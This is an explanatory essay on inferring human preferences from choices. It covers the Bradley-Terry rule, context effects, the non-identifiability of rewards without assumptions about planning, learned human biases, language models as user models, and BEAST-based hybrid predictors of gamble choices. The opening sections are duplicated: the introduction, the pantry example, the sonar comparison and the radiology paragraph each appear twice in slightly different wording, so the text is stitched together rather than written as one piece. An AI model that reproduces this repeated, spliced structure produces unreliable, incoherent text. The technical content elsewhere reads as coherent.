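# Combining psychological user models with neural networks to infer preferences, and what this does to interpretability

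## What a user model does in preference inference

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from what that person does. A video site does it when it turns a history of clicks into a ranking of videos, and companies that train chatbots do it when they turn many comparisons between pairs of answers into a way of scoring any answer. Asking people for the scoring rule directly would not work, because most people can pick the better of two summaries of an article, but few could write down a function that ranks every possible summary. The system instead collects choices and infers the values behind them. To do this it needs a user model, which is an account of how values lead to choices. Every method of preference inference contains one, even if it is a single line of algebra that few people would call psychology.

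### Behaviour and preference

A person's preferences are what they value about the options in front of them, and their choices can be a poor guide to those preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The pantry never runs out of milk, and the owner loves some of the unfamiliar foods it orders. But the owner cannot stop eating Doritos when they are within reach, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos disappear quickly, the pantry keeps ordering large bags, and the owner eats far more of them than they want to. The pantry is excellent at predicting what its owner will eat, but it has not learned what they want to eat.

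Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the data record only behaviour, and the mental state of interest has to be inferred from it. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires a physical theory that gives the speed of sound at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Behavioural data also need a theory to interpret them, though this is easy to overlook because they seem to make sense without one. More data would not replace the theory. Ten more years of eating records would improve predictions of how fast a large bag empties, but would not show whether the owner was glad to have it in the house.

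The same problem arises outside shopping. Developers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs that read X-rays, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that predicts diagnoses perfectly will also reproduce the errors radiologists make when they are tired.

"Preference" has more than one meaning in this work. In a note, Kleinberg and colleagues define it as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. Many technical papers use the word in a weaker sense, for the stable values that guide a person's present choices once slips and noise are set aside. The two could differ a lot for the Doritos eater, because correcting for noise would remove the evening when they grabbed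 the wrong bag but leave the temptation fully in place. An economist of the older revealed-preference school, which takes choices themselves as the proper object of study, might even deny that the pantry has missed anything. The owner's complaint seems to me the best evidence against that view.

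## What a user model does in preference inference

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from what they do. A video site does it when it turns a history of clicks into a ranking, and companies that train chatbots do it when they turn many comparisons between pairs of answers into a way to score any answer. They can't just ask people for the scoring rule, because most people can pick the better of two summaries of an article, but few could write down a function that ranks every possible summary. Inferring values from choices requires some account of how values lead to choices, which is called a user model. Every method of preference inference contains one, even if it is a single line of algebra that is not usually thought of as psychology.

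### Behaviour and preference

A person's preference is what they value about the options in front of them. Their behaviour, meaning what they end up choosing, can be a poor guide to it. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) illustrates this with an invented "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The milk never runs out, and the owner likes some of the unfamiliar foods it orders. But the owner cannot stop eating Doritos when they are within reach, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records Doritos disappearing quickly and keeps ordering large bags, so the owner eats far more of them than they want to. The pantry predicts very accurately what its owner will eat, but this differs from what the owner wants to eat.

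Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the goal concerns a mental state that has to be inferred from data on behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing from physics how fast sound travels at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Behavioural data also need a theory to interpret them, but it is easy to skip because the data seem to make sense without one. More data would not remove this need. Ten more years of eating records would help predict how quickly someone finishes a large bag of snacks, but would not show whether they were glad to have it in the house.

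The same problem arises outside shopping. Developers usually use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs that read X-rays, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that predicts their diagnoses perfectly will also repeat the errors they make when tired.

Papers differ on what they mean by "preference". In a note, Kleinberg and colleagues define it as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. Many technical papers mean something weaker: the stable values that guide a person's present choices, leaving aside slips and noise. For the Doritos eater, these could differ a lot. Correcting for noise would remove the evening when they grabbed the wrong bag by mistake, but it would leave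 the temptation in place. An economist in the "revealed preference" tradition, which takes choices themselves as the proper object of study, might deny that the pantry has missed anything, though the owner's complaint is decent evidence against that view.

### The Bradley-Terry rule

The most common user model descends from a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its general form, the probability that a person picks option i is

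p(i) = exp(b u_i) / sum_j exp(b u_j)

Here u_i is the latent utility of option i, an unobserved number for how much the person values it. The function exp turns any utility, positive or negative, into a positive weight. The sum runs over every option j on offer, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number b sets how closely choices follow utility. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b grows they pick the best option nearly every time. With b = 1 and two options, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. Economists call the formula the logit rule, and it is also called the Boltzmann rule.

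Only differences in utility matter, since adding 10 to every option's utility changes no probability. Because b appears only multiplied by utility, the formula can give the same probabilities for a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly and a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The scale of the utilities and b are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not single out their values. Researchers often set b to 1.

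*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the standard formula for training language models on human comparisons is this same rule with two options. A neural network called a reward model gives each answer a score, which serves as u. Developers then adjust the network to lower its negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error. For each comparison, they take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked, flip the sign, and add up the results. The error per comparison is 0.69 for a model that always gives even odds and 0.11 for one that always gives 90% to the answer people pick. The survey also warns that pooling comparisons from many raters with different tastes produces a single score whose content depends on who was sampled and how, and that there is no reason to regard it as a neutral "human preference".

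The rule also assumes that the more consistently people choose one answer over another, the more strongly they prefer it. This assumption about people is sometimes wrong. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives two examples. In the first, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one answer contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the rule assigns both pairs the same utility gap, even though the medical advice could endanger someone's life.

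### Running the rule backward

The Bradley-Terry rule converts utilities into choice probabilities. Preference inference uses Bayes's rule to go the other way, from observed choices to utilities. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible set of utilities before any choice is observed. It then multiplies each prior probability by the probability that those utilities would have produced the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

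People seem to infer one another's preferences in a similar way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) begins with Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. In the paper's candy example, the utility of any candy is either 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the expected utility of candy X is 1.40. Seeing someone choose X over one other candy raises this estimate to 1.51, and seeing someone choose it over two others raises it to 1.56. If both bags on offer contain X, the choice gives no information about X, and the estimate stays at 1.40.

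Jern and colleagues then asked 85 undergraduates to order 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The model's ordering matched the average human ordering with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the options were electric shocks and participants judged which ones a person could best tolerate, the correlation fell to between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on how the model compared choices. A further experiment found that people do not expect others always to choose the best option. Observers drew stronger conclusions after seeing someone make the same choice several times, but the repetition would have told them nothing new if they had assumed that the person always chooses the best option.

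They also compared the choice model with a regression that has no theory of choice and uses ten surface features, such as the number of candies in the rejected bags. On choices held out from fitting, the regression averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, against the choice model's 0.98 and 0.90. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted weights small, raised the regression to 0.85 and 0.88, which left the choice model clearly better on candy but barely better on shocks. The regression had only 37 choices to learn from in each run, and a built-in theory helps most when data are this scarce.

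The experiments support the idea that inverting a choice model is a natural way to interpret behaviour, and that it produces inferences other people recognise. They don't establish that the inferences are correct, because the people choosing candy were hypothetical and had no real preferences to check the answers against. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that children's inferences from this kind of evidence also fit a simple model of choice.

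### When the other options matter

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their two utilities. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real choices often violate it. With b = 1, the difference between the two utilities is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. Under the softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility, the utility gap in favour of Paris is ln(70/30) = 0.85. Now add a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee. People have little reason to take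 it, but in the paper's example its presence raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. If 58% choose Paris and 2% choose London without coffee (an illustrative split), the gap between Paris and London with coffee shrinks by more than half, to ln(58/40) = 0.37, although nobody's tastes have changed. Under the softmax rule, a third trip with a 2% share would have drawn from the other two in proportion, leaving them at 68.6% and 29.4%.

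When the other options on offer alter the relative choice of two options, as here, the change is called a context effect. The version with an inferior decoy is the attraction effect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) explains that it also violates a weaker principle called regularity, which holds that a new option can never raise the share of an old one, whereas London's share rose from 30% to 40%. Another context effect, the similarity effect, needs no decoy. If a commuter drives half the time and rides a red bus the other half, and a blue bus is added that differs only in colour, the commuter will presumably still drive half the time and split the rest evenly between the buses. The Bradley-Terry rule then yields a utility gap of ln(50/25) = 0.69 between the car and the red bus, where before it yielded none.

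How much this matters in practice depends on the setting. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that attraction, similarity and compromise effects all robustly shift the relative shares that the logarithm above turns into utility. (In a compromise effect, an option gains from sitting between two extremes.) In one laboratory study, *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, people choosing among gambles took the option that the decoy favoured 57.3% of the time, its competitor 40.8%, and the decoy itself about 1%. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) examined 3.6 million wine transactions in British grocery stores and found an attraction effect of only roughly one percent, which was weaker still among people who bought wine often. The ten-point jump in the London example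 is therefore fairly large for everyday purchases. But many systems learn by asking users to compare a few options that the system has selected, which is closer to the laboratory setting than to grocery shopping.

The statement that nobody's tastes changed is a theoretical assumption. De Peuter and colleagues note that some researchers took context effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences, in which case there is no fixed gap to recover. More recent theories treat preferences as stable and attribute the instability to how people compare options. A person who is unsure how good the London trip is can still see that it is clearly better than another trip, which is some reason to rate it more highly.

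### Explicit models, learned representations and hybrids

The trip example is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the process a model assumes and the process that produces the choices. The remedy closest to psychology is to write down a better process. An explicit psychological user model describes how utility, beliefs, biases and limits produce a person's choices, using parameters with psychological names. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point to false beliefs and inconsistent treatment of time as things such a model should cover.

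The effect of delay on choice is a good example because equations for it already exist. Many people would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, yet would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 the day before. A standard model multiplies every delayed reward by a factor β, and by a further factor δ for each day of waiting. Suppose β is 0.4 and δ is almost 1. Tomorrow's $10 is then worth about $4, less than $5 now. Next weekend's sums are both delayed, so they are worth about $2 and $4, and the person prefers the larger one. The same taste for money produces both choices, and β measures the pull of the present separately from the value of the reward. With a model like this, the pantry could attribute some of the Doritos eaten to β rather than to a love of Doritos. The model would still have no term for the size of the bag or a bad day at work.

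A neural network can pick up such influences without anyone listing them. It forms a learned representation, a set of internal variables learned from the data, with no meanings assigned in advance. This gives it great expressive power, meaning that it can represent a wide range of behaviour patterns. It may even approach the noise ceiling, the best prediction any model could reach given that people sometimes answer the same question differently. But when a network is trained only on choices, nothing labels one internal variable as value and another as temptation.

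A hybrid model has at least one part fixed by psychological theory and at least one part learned from data by a neural network or another flexible method. De Peuter and colleagues built one from a psychological theory of context effects. The theory was too slow to compute directly, so they trained surrogate networks to reproduce its output. A chatbot's reward model is arguably a hybrid too, though its only psychological part is the Bradley-Terry rule, and a network supplies the utilities.

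### What it means for such a model to be interpretable

The usual argument for keeping an explicit part is that it makes the model interpretable, but "interpretable" can mean several things. It can mean that the parameters have a stable meaning. If β measures how strongly a person favors immediate rewards, it should still measure that after someone refits the model to new choices from the same person or attaches a network to it. It can also mean that the model matches the process it describes, so a model in which people compare options attribute by attribute is interpretable in this sense only if people really do that. Finally, it can mean that a person can read the model and use it, for instance to find and correct a mistake about their taste in snacks.

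A model can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Anyone can read a table of Bradley-Terry utilities for the three trips, even though the choice process the model assumes is wrong. A simulation of how a brain weighs two holidays might match the process in every detail and still be useless to the holidaymaker. Stable meaning is the easiest property to lose without noticing, because the loss doesn't show up in prediction error. Suppose someone adds a neural network to the discounting model of the Doritos eater. If the network is flexible enough, it can account for the late-evening snacking on its own. β would keep its label, but it could then take almost any value without making the forecasts worse.

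The case for hybrids depends on whether a model can gain a neural network's expressive power while its parameters keep their meaning, its account of behavior still matches what people do, and its users can still understand it. A model could meet some of these conditions and not others, and better predictive accuracy doesn't show that it meets any of them.

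## Why choices alone do not fix preferences

A person's behaviour depends on both what they value and how they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Most methods of preference inference deal with this ambiguity by assuming that people choose the best option apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that without this assumption, any behaviour fits any preferences.

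### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R assigns a number to every action in every situation, much as latent utility assigns a number to every option. The planner p is whatever turns that reward function into action, so it includes the person's skill, habits, biases and blunders. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation:

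p(R) = π

The observer sees the policy π and has to infer the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. More data can't help this observer, who already predicts every action perfectly. Yet every reward function remains possible, because for any R we can define a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. Paired with R, this planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

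Some of the pairs of reward function R and planner that fit a person's choices resemble mistakes that real systems make. In one pair, R is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner always picks the option with the highest reward. A pantry system that assumes the person wanted every bag they ate is using this pair. Reversing the signs of both gives a second pair, in which the person hates everything they do and the planner always picks the worst option. In a third, R is zero everywhere, so the person values nothing and acts by reflex.

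An assistant that can observe only a person's behaviour can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Regret is the reward it loses by not acting optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

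When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work for inferring preferences from choices. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Running a pair's planner on its reward function outputs the policy, so any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But a few extra lines of code turn that shortest program into any of the three silly pairs. For example, "reward 1 for what the person does" is a short wrapper around a description of what the person does. The silly pairs are therefore close to the minimum length, and the sensible pair can't be much shorter. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair from its mirror image,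 in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans exactly backwards, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the silly ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of such effects for every bias. It also has to define what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. The conjecture seems plausible but is hard to make precise. All the results about simplicity also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has the shortest code.

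None of this shows that people lack preferences or that nobody can infer them. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, and that a machine would need some too. They call these normative assumptions, and they compare this conclusion to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be.

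The argument also covers only what an observer can see from outside. In the poker example, Alice calls a bet by Bob while holding a very strong hand. She may want the money and rely on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. For this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. Reading Alice's decision procedure would show which goal she has, because one version calculates from the cards and the other from Bob's manner, but only if the variables in the procedure mean what their names suggest. An explicit user model has to meet the same condition.

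### A worked example

In practice, a developer can dismiss the planner that always picks the worst option, but choosing between ordinary explanations that differ by degree is much harder.

Suppose a person has crisps within reach every evening and eats them on 80% of evenings. The log-odds of eating them are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with b = 1, this would be the utility of eating the crisps compared with leaving them. But suppose that two things push the person toward the bag: the value u they place on eating crisps, and a temptation t that they would rather be without. Then

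u + t = 1.39

Any values of u and t that add up to 1.39 predict 80% equally well. The person might like crisps and feel no temptation (u = 1.39, t = 0), or dislike them and feel a lot (u = -1.39, t = 2.78). Observing more evenings would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Adding a neural network to the model would split the same 1.39 among three terms.

A different kind of evidence can help. Suppose that, when asked a day ahead, the person wants crisps for the following evening 35% of the time. The log-odds are then ln(0.35/0.65) = -0.62. If temptation plays no part a day ahead, u = -0.62 and t = 1.39 + 0.62 = 2.01. The person would on balance prefer not to eat the crisps, but temptation outweighs that preference.

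This needs at least two assumptions: that the person feels no temptation a day ahead, and that their day-ahead answers are exactly as noisy as their evening choices. It also takes the answers at face value. Changing any of these changes the result:

| Assumption about the day-ahead answer | u | t |
|---|---|---|
| No temptation, equal noise, honest answer | -0.62 | 2.01 |
| The person already feels a quarter of the temptation | -1.29 | 2.67 |
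| The answer is twice as noisy (b = 0.5) | -1.24 | 2.62 |
| Embarrassment lowers the log-odds of saying yes by 1 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

All four rows reproduce both the 80% and the 35% exactly. In the last row, the person does want the crisps but is shy about admitting it. The second question therefore narrows down the preference only if we assume how answers given a day ahead relate to values, and that assumption is a small psychological theory.

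### Inferring values and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a larger theory of this kind and inverted it to infer preferences from choices. In their example, a person walks across a grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. The model divides the value of a meal that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience, so a donut is more tempting up close than it was from a distance. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this change of mind, takes the shortest route to the café, and goes into a donut store on the way. A "sophisticated" walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

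The program takes many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and walker type, and uses Bayes's rule to calculate how probable each one is given the route. Even a single walk can reveal something about preferences. If a naive walker heads for the café and ends up with a donut, they must value the café more than the donut, or they would not have set off that way. But they must not value it so much more that they could walk past the store.

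In one test, the walker ended up at the donut store twice and once took the long way round to the café. The model with a theory of temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model without that theory inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This is weak support, because the reported margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. A separate group of 120 people first saw the walker make two trips that suggested a liking for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation or avoiding it. But when 71 others saw one walk without that background and wrote their own explanations, they more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences.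 For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer donut store, or might have thought the noodle shop was open. The model also gave these explanations more weight than temptation. It could represent the competing explanations, but one walk was not enough to settle which was right.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

A model like this can include only the biases that psychologists have already thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn people's biases from data instead. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they misjudged the time. A program that accounted only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the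 night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

The experiment used twelve simulated people, or "demonstrators", whose true rewards the researchers knew. They moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. One planned optimally, five had biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six. A network had to learn how a demonstrator planned and use this to infer the rewards.

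Any reward can fit a person's choices if nothing is assumed about how they plan, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way across similar grids. One method also used the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 grids. Another had no known rewards, but its network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adapted.

In the results below, "reward recovered" is the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. "Actions predicted" is the accuracy of predicted actions on new grids for the demonstrator that planned optimally. That accuracy looks low partly because several moves are often equally good.

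| Source of the planner | Reward recovered (average of 12) | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network imitating a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
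| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 25.7% |

The network with the fewest assumptions predicted actions best but recovered almost none of the reward. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The same network recovered 86.4% of the reward when it started from optimal planning, so the failure came from the missing assumption, not a lack of capacity.

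Shah and colleagues still judged that the learned planners lost far more in precision than they gained by learning biases. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Their judgment seems a little harsh, because the exact calculation recovered only 8.7% when the same demonstrator chose noisily, and it did worse than the network on average across all twelve demonstrators. They recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases, which is roughly what a hybrid model is. Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, which should narrow the gap in precision, but they would still need some assumption about how behaviour relates to reward.

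### What a correct model of bias can add

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's choices often reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational person's choices do. In their driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward settings the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four settings, so the observer learned almost nothing (an information gain of 0.004, where 1.39 would identify the setting for certain). A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged in the same way if speed mattered little to them, but drove off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. The information gain was 0.70, about half the maximum.

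The same thing happens with the Bradley-Terry rule. Someone who picks one answer over another 73% of the time reveals how much they prefer it, if the rule correctly describes their noise. Always picking it would reveal only that they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-option problems, noisy choices can identify the reward completely, while perfectly rational choices give no information about it.

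Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning in small random environments. All except a model of loss aversion made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did, at some strength of the bias. These results assume that the observer knows both the bias and its strength, so they show how much information irrational behaviour can contain, but a real observer would recover less. The people were also simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the answer against.

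### What a wrong model costs

When the observer in these simulations wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences were often very poor. Chan and colleagues found that its beliefs about the reward could end up worse than before it saw any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. The observer assumes the walker considered both, and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

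A roughly correct model was often good enough. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noisy rationality in many cases. So did a model that treated a walker who plans only a few steps ahead as one who discounts the future steeply, although these are different forms of short-sightedness.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how inference errors grow with errors in the human model. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from real behaviour. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. They first showed that when actions vary continuously, then for any data and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred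 one. They constructed this person by altering the behaviour at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

Their second result excludes these cases with a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never pushes them toward vanilla. Under this condition,

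expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 keeps the expected squared error to 0.04 or less. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so improving the psychology is worth the effort even if it never becomes perfect. The condition can fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it does.

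The result doesn't guarantee that a model which predicts well will also infer preferences well, because the divergence in the formula compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, which the observer doesn't know. In the crisps example, the true u is -0.62. At that value, a model that leaves out temptation predicts crisps on 35% of evenings, far from the actual 80%. But the observer fits u to the data and gets 1.39, at which the model's prediction matches the data perfectly. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside by assuming that the data identify a single best reward when the human model is correct, so their result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

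They also tested real behaviour from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's location using models that mixed near-perfect play with this imitation. The estimates improved as the models became more like the players. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and adding more of the imitation always moved the model directly toward human play. Correcting for the wrong bias could change a model without bringing it closer to how people behave.

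*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and several later papers assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. This would matter in an owner's first month with a smart pantry, when they may order a food just to find out whether they like it.

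### Language models as user models

Large language models may be a poor source for the missing assumptions, even though they have been trained on an enormous amount of writing about why people do things. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, with a large dataset of human decisions. Both when simulating people and when predicting them, the models deviated from what people actually chose and were closer to expected value theory, in which a person multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Someone who chose this way would always take a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $45, but many real people would take the $45.

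Liu and colleagues also found that the models' inferences from other people's decisions correlated highly with human inferences, because people too tend to assume that others are rational. Tests that use human judgement as the standard, such as the café and donuts test, can therefore mislead: if human observers overestimate how rational other people are, an algorithm can make the same mistake and still match their judgements.

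Language models' errors don't all point in one direction. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had the models predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both predicted more caution than the participants showed, whereas expected value theory predicts none. Newer models may well do better. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, though often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. But they measured the models' own choices, and a model could choose like a person and still misjudge why people choose as they do. Using a language model to interpret choices still means adopting a theory of the person, but one that is hard to inspect and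 may change with the next release.

With an explicit model, people can at least see the theory and dispute it. A developer who writes t = 0 has made a claim about the crisps eater, and asking the eater a day ahead is one way to test it. The claim may still be wrong, and a mistake in either direction can do harm. A pantry whose model leaves out temptation buys too much, as the one with the Doritos did. A pantry whose model treats embarrassment as reluctance takes away food that its owner enjoys. Both models could predict tomorrow's snacking perfectly, so the developer would not discover the mistake from the forecasts.

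## Using psychological predictions as inputs or training data

The loosest way to combine a psychological theory with a flexible machine-learning model is to give the model the theory's predictions and let the data override them. The predictions can serve as extra inputs, or the model can train on choices simulated from the theory before it trains on real ones. Neither method limits what the trained model can predict. The best-developed examples rely on a theory called BEAST and concern choices between gambles, which a few numbers can describe completely.

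### How BEAST works

Ido Erev and colleagues published BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) in 2017. It assumes that people have a rough idea of what a gamble is worth on average, but that a few outcomes that happen to come to mind also sway them. A person picks option B over option A if

(BEV_B - BEV_A) + (ST_B - ST_A) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value, ST is the average of a small mental sample of its outcomes, and e is random noise, which shrinks when the choice is trivial.

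Suppose option A is $1 for sure, and option B is a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $5 and a 10% chance of losing $30. The gamble's expected value is $1.50, so the best estimate favours it by 50 cents. Each outcome in the mental sample comes from one of four sampling tools:

- The unbiased tool draws outcomes with their true probabilities, so someone who draws only a few may never think of the loss.
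- Equal weighting treats the $30 loss as just as likely as the $5 win, which makes the gamble look terrible.
- The sign tool keeps only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, so winning $5 seems no better than winning $1.
- Pessimism picks the worst outcome, which is the $30 loss.

Three unbiased draws have a 73% chance of all being wins, in which case the gamble leads by $4 on the sample and $4.50 overall. If one of the three is a loss, the sample average falls to -$6.67 and the sure dollar leads by $7.17 overall. Without noise, the model therefore predicts that 73% of people take the gamble. If one of the three draws were always pessimistic, it would predict that nobody does.

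With these parts, BEAST reproduces 14 known departures from rational choice. For example, people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them, and too little once they have experienced the gamble.

### Predictions as inputs

Learning algorithms that used no psychology were poor at predicting choices between gambles when data were scarce. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes an early hybrid that finished 14th of 25 in a 2015 competition to predict such choices. The 13 models above it were all variants of BEAST, but the hybrid beat every learning method that used no behavioural theory.

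Psychological Forest, published in 2017, draws more heavily on BEAST. Its inputs include the numbers that define the two gambles and simple comparisons between them, such as the difference in expected value. Twelve more inputs come from the ideas behind BEAST. One of them is the chance that B turns out better than A minus the chance that it turns out worse, which for the gamble above is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. The last input is BEAST's prediction of how many people will choose B.

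The learner uses decision trees to combine these inputs. A tree sorts gambles by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether BEAST predicts that over 60% of people will choose B, and assigns a choice rate to each group. Psychological Forest averages the predictions of many trees. Its successor, BEAST-GB, uses the same inputs but applies gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain.

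*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a second competition, held in 2018. The organisers released data on 210 choice tasks and asked entrants to predict the choice rates in 60 new ones. They kept the new tasks secret until after the deadline so that nobody could tune a model to them. Entrants submitted twenty models in time, and all but one used some behavioural theory.

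BEAST-GB won with a mean squared error of 0.0057 between predicted and observed choice rates, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 7.5 percentage points. Plonsky and colleagues also calculate that BEAST-GB has a "completeness" of 92.6%, on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a model at the noise ceiling scores 100%.

BEAST-GB's win is only limited evidence that machine learning improves predictions. The runner-up, a modified BEAST without machine learning, had an error of 0.0059. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the 60 test tasks, the runner-up beat BEAST-GB about 40% of the time.

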